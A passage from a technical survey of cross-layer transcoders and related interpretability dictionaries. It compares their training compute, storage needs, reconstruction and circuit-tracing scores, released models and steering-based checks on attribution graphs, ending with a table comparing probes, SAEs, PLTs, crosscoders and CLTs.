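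Training a complete collection of single-layer dictionaries also takes a lot of compute. Google DeepMind (2024) produced the first Gemma Scope collection of SAEs with about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so the collection took roughly ten times the compute Ameisen and colleagues estimate for one CLT on the same model. The collection contains hundreds of SAEs in many sizes, for more than one model, so a single set would take far less compute.

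### One budget for all layers

Zhuo and colleagues used Cross-Layer TopK to set the number of active latents in a CLT directly. With JumpReLU, researchers control that number only through a penalty, so they may need several training runs to reach the number they want. For each token, Cross-Layer TopK scores every latent by multiplying its activation by the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, then keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents across all 36 layers.

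They compared this with three other CLTs of the same size. Per-Layer TopK, which despite its name is a CLT and not a set of PLTs, keeps ten latents at each layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget across all layers and all tokens in a training batch. The last two columns are averages over 100 prompts.

| Method | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents | Replacement score | Completeness score |
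|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK explained 5.1 percentage points more of the variance than JumpReLU, with 20% fewer active latents. Most of this gain comes from using TopK, since Per-Layer TopK achieves 4.5 points of it. JumpReLU may also have done badly because so many of its latents were dead, meaning inactive for about the last 8 million training tokens. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU sensitive to the strength of the penalty and used a different penalty from Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't show how Anthropic's own method would have done.

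BatchTopK did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training, with 26.98% unexplained. But it limits the number of active latents across a whole batch, so using it on a single text requires a fixed threshold for each latent. Zhuo and colleagues estimated each latent's threshold from batches in which that latent had been active. This made the thresholds too high, so too few latents were active.

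Sharing the budget across layers made more difference to the circuits, raising the replacement score (the share of influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt) from 0.577 to 0.617. As in the earlier telephone example, this score is roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the path length. By that estimate, the higher completeness score accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and slightly shorter paths account for the rest. JumpReLU had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents. Unexplained variance is therefore an unreliable guide to how much of a circuit researchers can trace with a CLT.

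The budget went mainly to the middle layers, peaking at 14.36 active latents at layer 16. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents had a correlation of 0.85 with the variance that ten latents had left unexplained.

Layer 36 averaged only 0.90 active latents per token, so it has no active latent of its own on at least a tenth of tokens. The CLT still explains at least about 94% of that layer's variance, and latents from earlier layers probably account for much of that. As with the early layers of GPT-2, we can't tell from how latents are allocated across layers whether the CLT is merging duplicate latents or skipping steps in the computation.

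Exactly 360 latents are active on each token, so the GPUs can exchange and decode those and skip the rest. This shortened a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. By Zhuo and colleagues' formulas, it reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 56, so most of the remaining time probably goes to moving data. At the faster speed, a full run on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 4,900 GPU-hours instead of 14,200. The true figure is somewhat higher, because training starts with 3,600 active latents per token and reduces the number gradually.

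By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the same run should take only about 1,000 H100-hours at half the GPU's maximum speed, even without skipping inactive latents. Slower GPUs and the extra decoding pass that revives dead latents could each explain part of the difference. Still, estimates based on arithmetic alone may be several times too low.

Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained variance slowly. Doubling the number of latents lowered it by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number of active latents lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for total latents continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many latents, or seven trillion weights. Zhuo and colleagues measured this trend only between 8,192 and 32,768 latents per layer because of the resources needed to train larger dictionaries.

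### Libraries and released CLTs

Open libraries have made it practical for academic groups to train smaller CLTs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present one that covers training, automatic labelling of latents, attribution graphs and interventions. They used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on about 300 million tokens, with 65,536 latents at each of the 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or about 140 GPU-hours. The CLT has about 20 billion weights by the formula above, and it leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained.

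Storage can be as much of an obstacle as GPU time. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the activations from all layers of a Llama model this size take more than 130 terabytes per billion tokens. Draye and colleagues compressed the activations for their run to around 4 terabytes. Researchers can instead recompute activations during training and store almost nothing, but this is slower if they use the same activations several times. Training a full set of PLTs requires the same activations, but not all at once.

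Researchers who only want to use a CLT can download one. Besides Google's, there are CLTs for Gemma 2 2B with 426,000 and 2.5 million latents, and one for Llama 3.2 1B with 524,000. bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* cover the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Zhuo and colleagues have released theirs for Qwen3-8B, the largest open model in this group. Anthropic trained a 30-million-latent CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion tokens but has not released it.

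PLTs exist for larger models, including a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Hanna and Ameisen studied and Gemma 3 27B, which is covered by Google's collection. They may also need less text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B on 32 H200s, and the loss generally stopped improving after about 4,000 steps, or 16 million tokens. This doesn't show that these PLTs were as good as dictionaries trained on billions of tokens.

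### Reading and checking the graphs

Many studies can use the same trained CLT, but each new graph requires roughly one backward pass through the model for every active latent. The Haiku CLT averages 235 active latents per token, so a 50-token prompt has almost 12,000. Researchers can reduce the number of passes by starting at the output and following only the most influential latents.

People then have to interpret the resulting graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes even on addition, where they could check a latent against every possible input. For example, they labelled one latent as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for concepts such as refusal, where no such check exists.

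Dead latents and unexplained variance add to the work. If the dead latents in the JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B were spread evenly over the layers, about 39 billion of its 94 billion weights contributed nothing. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding a training term to keep latents alive can give a false impression of improvement, because some of the revived latents may be useless. They also report that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

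Testing a graph by intervention can involve hundreds of runs per prompt. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme at the line break before it writes the line, and that steering changed the rhyme only when applied there. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same effect in seven pairings of four small open models with six released cross-layer transcoders. For each pairing, Jacopin tried eight steering strengths at each of 20 to 32 prompt positions, for a total of up to 256 settings.

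The best injection strength varied from 1 to 25. The highest probability of the new rhyme word was 0.85 in one combination and less than one in a million in another, and only two combinations gave effects large enough to change the text. In one case, injecting a different latent increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability. A researcher who tries one latent at one strength could therefore reject a correct graph. There is also a risk of confirming a wrong graph if the researcher tries hundreds of settings and reports the best. To guard against this, Jacopin also injected random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, none of these raised the probability of its own word above 0.000004, whereas the chosen latent reached 0.48.

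Steering at the line break never changed the rhyme. The CLTs might have lacked the right latents, so Jacopin ran a test that needs no dictionary. It replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so missing latents are probably not the main reason steering failed. Cutting links between layers needs no dictionary either, and testing all 630 pairs of layers in a 36-layer model on one prompt takes fewer runs than Jacopin's largest grid would take on three prompts.

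### Comparing the methods

The table below uses the dimensions of Qwen3-8B and 32,768 latents per layer, except that the crosscoder has 32,768 in total because all layers share them. If it had as many latents in total as the CLT, it would have 348 billion weights. The crosscoder's training time comes from *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), whose crosscoders compare two or three training checkpoints of a model instead of many layers. The examples come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they give only a rough idea of the computing resources required.

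| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Weights | Example of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | Whether one chosen property is readable there | Which layer wrote it, and whether the model uses it | About 4,100 | Very little beyond collecting activations |
| SAE on one layer | Features that nobody thought to look for | How the model computes them, and which recur at other layers | 268 million | About 3 H200-hours for a single-layer transcoder |
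| PLTs on all layers | Possible steps from one layer to the next | Which latents at different layers are the same feature | 9.7 billion | About 28 H200-hours for Gemma 3 4B |
| Crosscoder on all layers | Which features several layers have in common | The order of the steps, if it reads all layers at once | 9.7 billion | 6–12 A100-hours for two or three checkpoints |
| CLT | Short paths, with one latent for a feature that spans layers | Whether the model takes steps that the path leaves out | 94.2 billion | 140 H100-hours for Llama 3.2 1B, and about 4,900 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B |
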